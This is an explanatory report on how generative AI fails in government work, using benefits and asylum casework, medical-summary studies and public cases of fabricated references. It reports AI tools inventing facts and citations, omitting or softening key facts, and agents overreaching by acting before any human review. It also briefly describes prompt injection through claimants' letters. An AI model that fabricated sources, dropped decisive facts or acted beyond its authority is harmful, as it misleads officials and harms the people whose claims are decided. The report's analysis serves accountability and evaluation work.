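# How AI fails in high-stakes government use, and who answers for it

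## What makes AI fail differently from conventional software in government?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code. Government bodies use it to summarise case files, look up rules and evidence, recommend decisions and, more recently, carry out administrative tasks. They have used conventional software to run benefits, taxes and licences for decades, and it has made serious mistakes. Generative AI makes some of the same mistakes, along with others that a payroll program or a tax database cannot make.

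Most generative AI for text uses a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the text before it. A developer trains the model on a very large body of writing. Training sets the numbers, commonly billions of them, that the model uses to calculate probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Nobody writes rules about benefits law into the model. The prompt is the instructions and material the model receives for one task. Because training covers few of an agency's own documents, agencies often add retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents from a store or the web and places them in the prompt. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it carry out a task in several steps and change things in other systems.

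Governments have adopted AI unevenly. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI, 58% of which were still in planning, pilot or development. It also reports that governments mostly used older techniques rather than generative models. The count dates from 2024, so it misses most of the agents now on the market.

### Four uses in one benefits office

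A caseworker at a benefits office might have to decide whether a claimant still qualifies for a disability allowance. The claimant applied with a doctor's letter, some payslips and a handwritten account of an ordinary day, and over eighteen months the file has grown to 300 pages.

The office could ask a language model to summarise the 300-page file in two pages for the caseworker. It could use the model to retrieve a passage from the manual or a page of the file when the caseworker asks which rule covers part-time work or where the latest payslip is. It could have the model recommend an outcome with reasons, such as refusal because earnings exceed the limit, and let the caseworker accept or reject them. Or it could let an agent act by checking the earnings against tax records, updating the claimant's record, stopping the payment and sending the letter.

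In the first three uses, someone at the office still has to act before a payment stops, but the agent may stop it before anyone looks.

Whether a use is high-stakes depends on what a person can lose and how much of the decision rests on the machine's output. Summarising staff meeting minutes and summarising a medical file are much the same task for the model, but only a mistake in the medical file can leave someone unable to pay the rent. US federal policy has a similar formal test for what it calls high-impact use. The stakes also depend on how easily the office can undo an error and how far the error spreads. A fault in a shared tool can affect every file in the office, while a caseworker who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in their own files.

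### How conventional software fails

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules, and the computer applies them. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such programs hand-coded systems and place them first on a scale of five classes. Glass-box systems come next. They derive their rules from data, but experts can still inspect those rules. One example is the statistical model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what a black-box system has learned. General-purpose systems, which include language models, are black boxes that a developer trains on a broad task, such as predicting the next word, and that others then adapt to particular jobs. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that pursue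 goals over many steps and affect their surroundings. Rystrøm and colleagues separate two classes only where the technical difference changes something of public value, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

They also reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government. In 31%, the researchers motivated their work with one kind of system and then studied another, and in 41% they drew wider conclusions than the system supported. It is easy to make the same mistake with Horizon and Robodebt, two of the best-known failures of government computing, which come up in arguments about AI although both were hand-coded.

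In about September 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that "bugs, errors and defects" sometimes produced illusory losses in branch accounts, and that some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the rollout. The Post Office maintained throughout that the data was accurate. From 2000 to 2013, it used that data to prosecute postmasters, who run branches under contract, and it held others liable for the supposed shortfalls. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. By mid-2025, about 10,000 claimants were eligible for financial redress.

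In Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, the rule itself was at fault. The law based a person's benefit for each fortnight on their income in that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services averaged the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared at the time. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment from those who did not, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

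In a hypothetical case, a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. The program averages the pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and so infers A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the worker earned nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

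According to the inquiry's own overview, which appears in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand, whereas from September 2016 the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notifications a week. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The online platform also had ordinary software faults, such as deleting income that people had already declared, but the scheme would have produced unlawful debts even without them.

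Investigators could identify a specific cause for both failures. Horizon had defects in its code, and Robodebt used a formula that a lawyer could check against the statute, as lawyers at the Department of Social Services did in late 2014, before the scheme began. The inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the automation as "extremely rigid". The rules stayed the same until people changed them. This rigidity caused much of the damage, but it also let the government work out which debts came from averaging and cancel them all. Conventional software can still be hard to investigate. Horizon's faults were intermittent, and postmasters complained about them for nearly two decades before a court accepted their case in 2019.

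### What changes with a language model

A rule for averaging earnings gives exactly one correct result for any set of earnings, so a tester can check whether conventional software applied it correctly. An AI model told to "summarise this file" has no single correct answer to match. Two careful caseworkers would write different but acceptable summaries, and a third might leave out the hospital letter that decides the claim. The office can test the model on a few hundred files to estimate how often it goes wrong, but it cannot list the right answers in advance, and a good score on one kind of file is weak evidence of how the model will perform on another.

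According to Rystrøm and colleagues, New York City deployed MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, without enough testing on local law, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. They say agencies more widely are tempted to rely on a supplier's general test scores instead of testing the model on their own task. The remedies proposed after Robodebt do not help much either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments open their "business rules and algorithms" to independent experts. A language model has no business rules in that sense, and a lawyer could not tell from its billions of numbers whether it applies the earnings limit correctly.

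The same file can also produce different answers on different runs. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the surrounding software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. Suppose that, at the point where a recommendation is decided, "meets the test" has a probability of 0.7 and "does not meet the test" has 0.3. About three runs in ten will then go against the claimant on identical evidence. Engineers can switch off the random draw, which removes most of the variation, but tiny differences in how shared computers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result in a close case. Human caseworkers vary too. If a claimant complains and the office runs the case again, it may get a different output from the one in dispute, so it needs to have kept the original.

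A conventional system keeps its program separate from the claimant's data. If a claimant types "approve this claim" into the address box, the system treats the words as an address and does not approve the claim. Attackers have long been able to slip commands into badly built forms, but programmers can dependably prevent this by passing the input to the database strictly as data. A language model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text, and there is no equally dependable way to mark which is which.

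With general-purpose AI, an outside company usually trains the model, chooses the data and designs the system, and often runs it on its own cloud. The agency cannot fully inspect or control the result. Rystrøm and colleagues call this "externalisation" and consider it the main shift with general-purpose systems. The supplier can replace or adjust the model, and the benefits office may notice only that the answers have changed. An agency that runs its own copy can keep the version fixed, but it then needs staff who can maintain it. The OECD names lack of skills as the most common obstacle to AI in government, and warns that it pushes agencies towards outsourcing and leaves them less able to judge what suppliers offer.

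The last difference is that a language model can write a fluent explanation for its output. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the figure, and recipients could not work out how the department had reached it. A language model would have supplied an explanation with every notice, polite and specific to the case. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees such text reflects the actual basis of the output, and that it can look authoritative even when it does not. This feeds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. People are already prone to this. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) recounts an experiment in which a robot guided 42 people through a staged fire emergency. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 of them kept following it.

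### Five kinds of failure

Five kinds of failure follow from these properties, and each has a working definition.

- An untraceable statement is one that lacks provenance, the record of where a statement came from (which source, which model and version, which prompt, and who edited it). The worst case is a fabrication, a false statement or non-existent source that a model presents as fact.
- Prompt manipulation means steering a model against its operator's wishes through the text that reaches it; the usual term is prompt injection when someone plants the text as an attack.
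- Model drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system behaves or how well it fits its task, whatever the cause.
- Overreach occurs when an AI system acts beyond its task or authority, or when people use it for work that nobody approved it for.
- Responsibility is unclear when nobody can identify the decision owner, the named person or office with the legal power to make a decision and the duty to explain and correct it.

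The exposure ratings in the table reflect both how easily the failure arises in each use and how far it can spread before a person has a chance to stop it. They are judgements based on how the four uses work, not on measurements.

| Failure | Summarising | Retrieving | Recommending | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraceable statement | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Prompt manipulation | Medium | High | Medium | High |
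| Model drift | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Overreach | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Unclear responsibility | Medium | Low | High | High |

Retrieving is fairly traceable, because a good tool shows the page it found and the caseworker can open it, but it is vulnerable to manipulation, since it pulls in text from people the office doesn't know. With summarising, if the summary omits the hospital letter and the caseworker refuses the claim, it is hard to say who decided that the letter did not matter. Yet summarising looks like the safest of the four, and offices may watch it least.

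### Which failures are new

The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the framework as calling AI risks "in many ways unique", a description that is about half right for these five failures.

Language models can invent a plausible document, complete with a date and a reference number, which is a new kind of failure. Horizon displayed false balances, but a conventional database that holds no record of a document returns nothing. Hostile input is older than language models, but prompt manipulation makes it easier to attempt. MITRE described spectacle frames with a printed pattern that defeated facial recognition, an attack that took a research team, whereas a claimant can try to steer a language model with a sentence in a letter.

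MITRE was already warning in 2021 that decisions by AI systems "aren't static", because developers keep updating data and models. This drift has got worse with general-purpose models, because the supplier often chooses when to make the updates.

Government software can overreach without AI. Before Robodebt, officers had used income averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the figure matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically to anyone who had not supplied other information that the department accepted, according to the inquiry's overview in Tasmanian Times. An AI agent can overreach in a new way because it picks its own steps, including steps that no programmer wrote down.

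Unclear responsibility is older than AI. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it in 2023. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of them: Mark Withnell had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and it referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. Both findings concern what officials told other officials rather than the raising of any particular debt, which the department had set out to do with as little human involvement as possible.

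Horizon has taken longer still. The law bars the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry from determining civil or criminal liability, so that falls to the courts. In 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, more than 28 years after Horizon was first installed, but warned that without more staff the date could slip by up to five years.

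Those investigators could at least work from a fixed formula or one supplier's code. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that with a general-purpose model, the developer, the platform provider and the agency each control only part of the outcome. When the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim on such a model's advice, it may not know whether the fault lay in the training data, the model's design or the wording of its own prompt.

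## What goes wrong when AI summarises a case file?

A two-page summary of a 300-page disability file has to leave out nearly everything, so it can mislead the caseworker even if every sentence in it is true. It can go wrong in four ways.

An invention is a statement that nothing in the file supports. In February 2026 Social Work Today quoted a social worker whose AI tool had summarised a conversation as indicating suicidal ideation, although the client had never raised the subject. An omission leaves out something the decision depends on, such as a hospital letter. A summary can also keep the facts but change their emphasis, so that a claimant who cannot wash without help "needs some support with personal care". And it can turn something possible, planned or disputed into settled fact. For example, if a doctor writes that a claimant might manage part-time work by spring, and the summary describes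 the claimant as fit for part-time work, the caseworker is weighing an opinion the doctor never gave.

Most measurements of these errors come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations, most of them staged, through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. Two of the products wrote physical examination findings into notes of telephone calls. One recorded that the clinic had already done a heart test when the patient still had to book it, and recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Raters in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) noticed the same loss of uncertainty in summaries of calls about heart-attack patients, where drugs that a doctor had only considered were recorded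 as given.

### Why omissions are hardest to notice

A caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary can search the file for its source. Nothing in the summary shows what was left out, so to find an omission the caseworker has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that looks for omissions. The software has no fixed list of claims to verify, so it must go through the whole record and identify which facts matter before it can check whether the summary covers them.

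Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 record summaries that the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote in August and September 2024. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and made-up information five times. Some information was missing because the tool could take in only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and several patients' notes were longer than that. Newer models accept far longer files, but the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, including one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

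AI checkers also tend to miss omissions. For a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often eight designs of AI checker scored the note with the error below the other. Chance would give 0.5. The checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Making the checker list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

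People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. The result suggests that omissions are hard to find because of the reading required, and that a person who does the reading can find them. How many errors reviewers catch overall is a separate problem.

### Counting the errors sentence by sentence

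Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of errors, reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested GPT-4-32k-0613, a 2023 model, in 18 experiments that mostly varied the prompt or the sequence of steps. In each experiment, the model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

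| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Sentences in the AI notes | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of those, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two error rates have different denominators. The 3.45% is a share of everything said in the consultation, including small talk, so the share of clinically relevant sentences that were omitted must be higher. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are the more dangerous error because each one is more likely to be major. But major omissions are more than three times as common as major inventions per note, as the last row of the table shows by dividing the study's counts by its 450 notes.

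The study uses "hallucination" for more than made-up facts. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, where the note denied something relevant that the consultation had established. The rest tied a condition to a cause nobody had given or mixed up unrelated topics.

The 84 major inventions amount to about 0.65% of the sentences. At that rate, a 40-sentence note has about a 23% chance of containing at least one, if errors are independent. Each sentence has a 99.35% chance of being free of major inventions, so the chance that all 40 are free of them is 0.9935⁴⁰, or about 77%.

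However, errors are probably not independent. A model that treats a phone call as a visit may write several false findings into one note and none into the next ten. In the scribe census, all 18 findings about an illness recorded against the wrong relative came from a single consultation. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 565 notes contained between 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how one merges duplicates. That many errors would have affected 37% to 61% of the notes if they were scattered at random, but they affected 31%. With this clustering, the chance of finding any major invention is below 23%, but a note with one is more likely to have others.

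The 23% is also an average over good and bad set-ups. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes. With their best-worded prompt for an ordinary note, it produced one major invention. An agency using the same model could get results anywhere in that range, depending on its set-up.

### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* describes the model as based on GPT-4, while *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by two critics of the scheme (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), identifies it as GPT-4o.

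The Home Office piloted the tool in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The department did not publish separate figures for the two faults. Decision-makers who used the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on transcripts per case. In the survey the department analysed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is probably about six people, because the survey had 26 responses.

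A sample of decisions made with the tool passed quality checks about as often as decisions made without it. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so this result doesn't show what a decision-maker would have done with one. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so anyone who doubted a line in the summary had to search the transcript for the passage.

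The tool went into operational use on 27 April 2026. Shortly before that, the Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, still gave the 2024 figures as the tool's error rates. An MP then asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and pointed to regular quality checks and a feedback process that the department was still setting out. He did not mention checking each summary before use, which had caught the 9%.

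Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers have no duty to check the AI's text against its source. Both accounts can be right, since an official can read a whole transcript without comparing the summary with it line by line. Alsherif and Deen also report that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews. This removes an easy check on omissions, because applicants know what was in their interviews and could spot what is missing without rereading 50 pages.

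### Changed emphasis in care records

Changed emphasis is hard to detect in a single summary, because every sentence may be defensible. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, exposed it by comparing pairs of summaries. Rickman took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's care records and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019 then summarised both versions. Any consistent difference between a model's male and female summaries had to come from the model.

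Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Gemma's did. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described the woman with the same record as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but summarised the woman's as "health complications".

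Rickman also checked whether the models made up diagnoses and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma mostly left out or softened women's conditions, so a fact-checker looking for false statements would have passed nearly all of its summaries. Councils allocate care according to need, so someone whose condition is described more softly could get fewer hours of help, though Rickman did not measure any effect on decisions. The records were short, at 500 words or fewer, and both models are now old. The more lasting result is that two models of similar size and date behaved so differently on the same records, and that nobody could have noticed the difference by reading one summary at a time.

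### Newer products

Later tests still find many errors. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, summarise 25 hospital admissions, then showed two clinicians up to ten suspected omissions per summary. An average of 5.6 per summary were clinically meaningful according to at least one clinician. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026), clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of breast cancer records and found 45% not thorough enough.

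Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 on tests of 20 AI scribes in simulated consultations. Nine fabricated information, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* adds that scribes missed key details about mental health. Each count includes any product that failed at least once, so the results show that the faults are widespread in the market, but not how often a given note is wrong.

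In the scribe census, 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified error, or 24.8% after setting aside invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented. But Fox and colleagues also found that the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Their strict instruction told AI reviewers to reject any suspected error they could defensibly reject. When they switched to a lenient instruction and kept everything else the same, the share of suspected errors that one reviewer accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error. A supplier's claim of a low error rate therefore means little until the agency knows what the supplier counted as an error.

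### How people compare

Officials also make mistakes when they summarise files, so an agency deciding whether to use AI needs to know whether the AI's mistakes would be worse. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. Their best structured AI set-up did better, with three inventions and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. However, the two studies may not have counted mistakes in the same way. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts and marked them by their own method, the clinicians invented slightly more than the model and omitted less. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and started from prompts used in its product.

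A study at a Dutch academic hospital found a similar result with a more independent design. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which was which. The AI summaries, written by a language model built into the hospital's record system, were more concise than the physicians' and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician wrote it and 85.3% when the AI did.

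AI scribes wrote much worse notes than clinicians in a 2026 study by the US Veterans Health Administration, which compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on five recorded consultations. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine. HealthDay reports that the gap was widest in a case of back pain, where the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. Some of that gap may be due to trouble hearing the recordings more than trouble summarising them. Two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. An AI working from a typed case file would not face those problems.

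Clinicians' notes are also an imperfect standard for judging AI summaries. Fox and colleagues had AI compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Missing facts were the most common fault in the larger collection. Some notes also dropped uncertainty, turning "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The audit was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose.

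Human writers also invent details, and in both direct comparisons where AI came close to people overall, its summaries were still less complete. It is unknown whether the same holds for benefits or asylum files. The Home Office compared decisions made with and without its tool, and Rickman compared one AI summary with another, but neither had officials summarise the same files. An agency could run that comparison on closed cases, provided the people marking the summaries have read the files first.

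## Can an official tell where an AI's statement came from?

Suppose a summary in the benefits office describes a claimant as fit for part-time work, and the caseworker wants to know who said so. It may have been the claimant's doctor, an earlier caseworker or nobody. To find out, the caseworker needs the statement's provenance, the record of where it came from.

If a colleague had written the summary, the caseworker could ask them where a statement came from. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because it produces its answer by predicting more text. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited six invented court decisions. TechCentral reports that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were.

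### How the trail breaks

A model can invent a source. It predicts each part of a reference (author, title, publisher or journal, year, page) as it would any other text, without looking up whether the work exists. The prediction is usually right for a famous work, but for an obscure one the model may combine the name of a scholar in the field, a title that scholar might have chosen and a real publisher.

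In a 2025 report for the Australian government, the consultancy Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. She had published blog posts with similar titles, according to a journalist's enquiry in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, and had written a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

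A reference can also lead to a real source that does not support the claim. Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a recommendation about modular software design. Carney did write an article in the journal issue cited, but according to the same enquiry he argued there against excessive conditions on benefits. Someone checking the reference would find Carney's article in that issue and might check no further. Deloitte blamed AI for errors in its citations, but did not explain in its letters to the government how it came to cite this article for that recommendation.

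The source of a statement can also be lost after the model has produced it. If the caseworker pastes "fit for part-time work" into the case notes, the phrase will appear under an official's name and a date, and the next caseworker will read it as an official's observation. A retrieval tool asked about the claimant's ability to work may also fetch that note and put it in the prompt as evidence. If the first caseworker also used the phrase in a letter, the file will contain two documents that agree only because both copied the same faulty summary. Hospitals have the same problem when AI-written notes enter patients' records.

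### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely. The search program fetches real documents, and the software around the model can supply their titles and links, so the model doesn't have to write them. A well-built tool can also block any reference that doesn't match a document it fetched.

An AI model may write a false reference even when its prompt contains the correct details. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had given AI tools the complete source list and the draft citations, and had asked the tools to complete the citations in a set style. The prompt presumably contained the correct details, but the output included false ones. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old, so a current model might do better at the same task.

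Retrieval does much less to prevent unsupported claims. The model still composes its sentence by prediction after reading the doctor's letter, and it can turn "might manage part-time work by spring" into "fit for part-time work" while linking to the correct page. The caseworker can see from the link which page the tool used, but not whether that page supports the sentence. The link may even discourage checking, because it makes the sentence look as if somebody has already checked it.

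Retrieval also does not reveal that a case note began as AI output unless someone labelled it. Search programs rank documents by how well they match the question, so a tidy AI-written note about a claimant's capacity for work may rank above the doctor's letter it misreported. These limits follow from how the tools work, but the public cases do not show how often each one causes trouble in government offices.

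### False references in published documents

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Comments were due by 10 June, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026). The organisation Article One had written to him two days earlier about problems in the text, and the news site News24 had then reported that some references were fictitious. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page document were invented, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

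Cabinet had already approved the draft. Malatsi told a parliamentary committee that his department had discovered the invented references only after the press did, iAfrica reported, and the department suspended two officials while it investigated. In a later interview, he said his office had been "very, very robust" in its comments on the policy from the first draft, but "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" because he had assumed officials would declare any reliance on AI. The department had told Parliament that a new draft would reach Cabinet in November 2026, but Malatsi now gives March 2027, according to iAfrica. The World Bank left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal.

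Within days, News24 checked another South African document, a white paper on immigration that Cabinet had recently approved, and found that 102 of its 148 references were fake, allAfrica reported. Several gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates, according to Legalbrief, so the count may include real works cited incorrectly as well as invented ones. The Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, more than three years earlier, according to its statement *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"*.

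The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar problem with two reports from October and November 2025. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive and links in the footnotes did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on reporting by *Der Spiegel*. One link supposedly led to a Microsoft page but had "APT29" in its address, a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. This suggests that the link was made up and had not simply expired. ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions".

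In the October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) say they cite primary sources wherever possible to support the agency's analysis. The corrected version has a change log with two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". A reader of the log cannot tell which references changed or that AI was involved.

| Document | References | Wrong or invented | Share | Who noticed |
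|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 67 | At least 6 | 9% | Article One and News24 |
| South Africa's immigration white paper | 148 | 102 | 69% | News24 |
| One of the two ENISA reports | 492 | 26 | 5% | University researchers |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because a wrong footnote is a broader category than an invented source.

The use of AI in Deloitte's Australian report is better documented. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers on benefits. The department agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code, but Deloitte's staff also used it at the end of the project to complete the citations and shorten a summary of a Federal Court case about Robodebt. The published summary contained errors, and according to TechCentral the report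 also attributed a non-existent quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte had trained the team to review AI output against source materials. It told the Department of Finance that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

A welfare academic noticed the false references and alerted a journalist, who contacted the department in August 2025. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of "the nature and cause of the errors". But in a letter of 8 September, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax.

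Accounts of the refund conflict. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, about 22%. That matches Rishniw's demand. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000. Since A$440,000 is worth about US$290,000, iAfrica's refund figure is probably the price of the whole contract in US dollars.

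Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September 2025. The version now online dates from 3 February 2026 and contains further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

In November 2025, The Independent reported fake citations in another Deloitte report, a 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte had made some use of generative AI in writing it, and later reissued it with corrected citations. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and it can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract.

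Deloitte told its Australian client that the corrections did not affect any finding or recommendation. That is plausible for the findings about computer code, because they rest on the code and the staff used AI for the citations only after finishing the review. It is harder to accept for legal and policy arguments, because readers rely on the references to judge whether they are sound. References added or completed after the text is written may not show where its statements came from, even when every source is real.

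Outsiders were able to find the errors in all these documents because the documents were public. Journalists don't read claimants' benefits files, so an invented source in one could go unnoticed until the claimant asked to see the file, or might never be found.

### The match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, could not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The police had first planned for the visiting fans to attend, but came to favour a ban because of their assessment of the violence around the club's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

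In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. The chief inspector of constabulary listed it first among eight inaccuracies in the police report (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave Parliament three explanations of where the match had come from. On 1 December he told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Someone else in the force had told Cooke's inspectors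 that the match was "an AI hallucination".

The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. The use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence in January. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had already asked him about AI once. The committee thought he had shown "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity" by not finding out.

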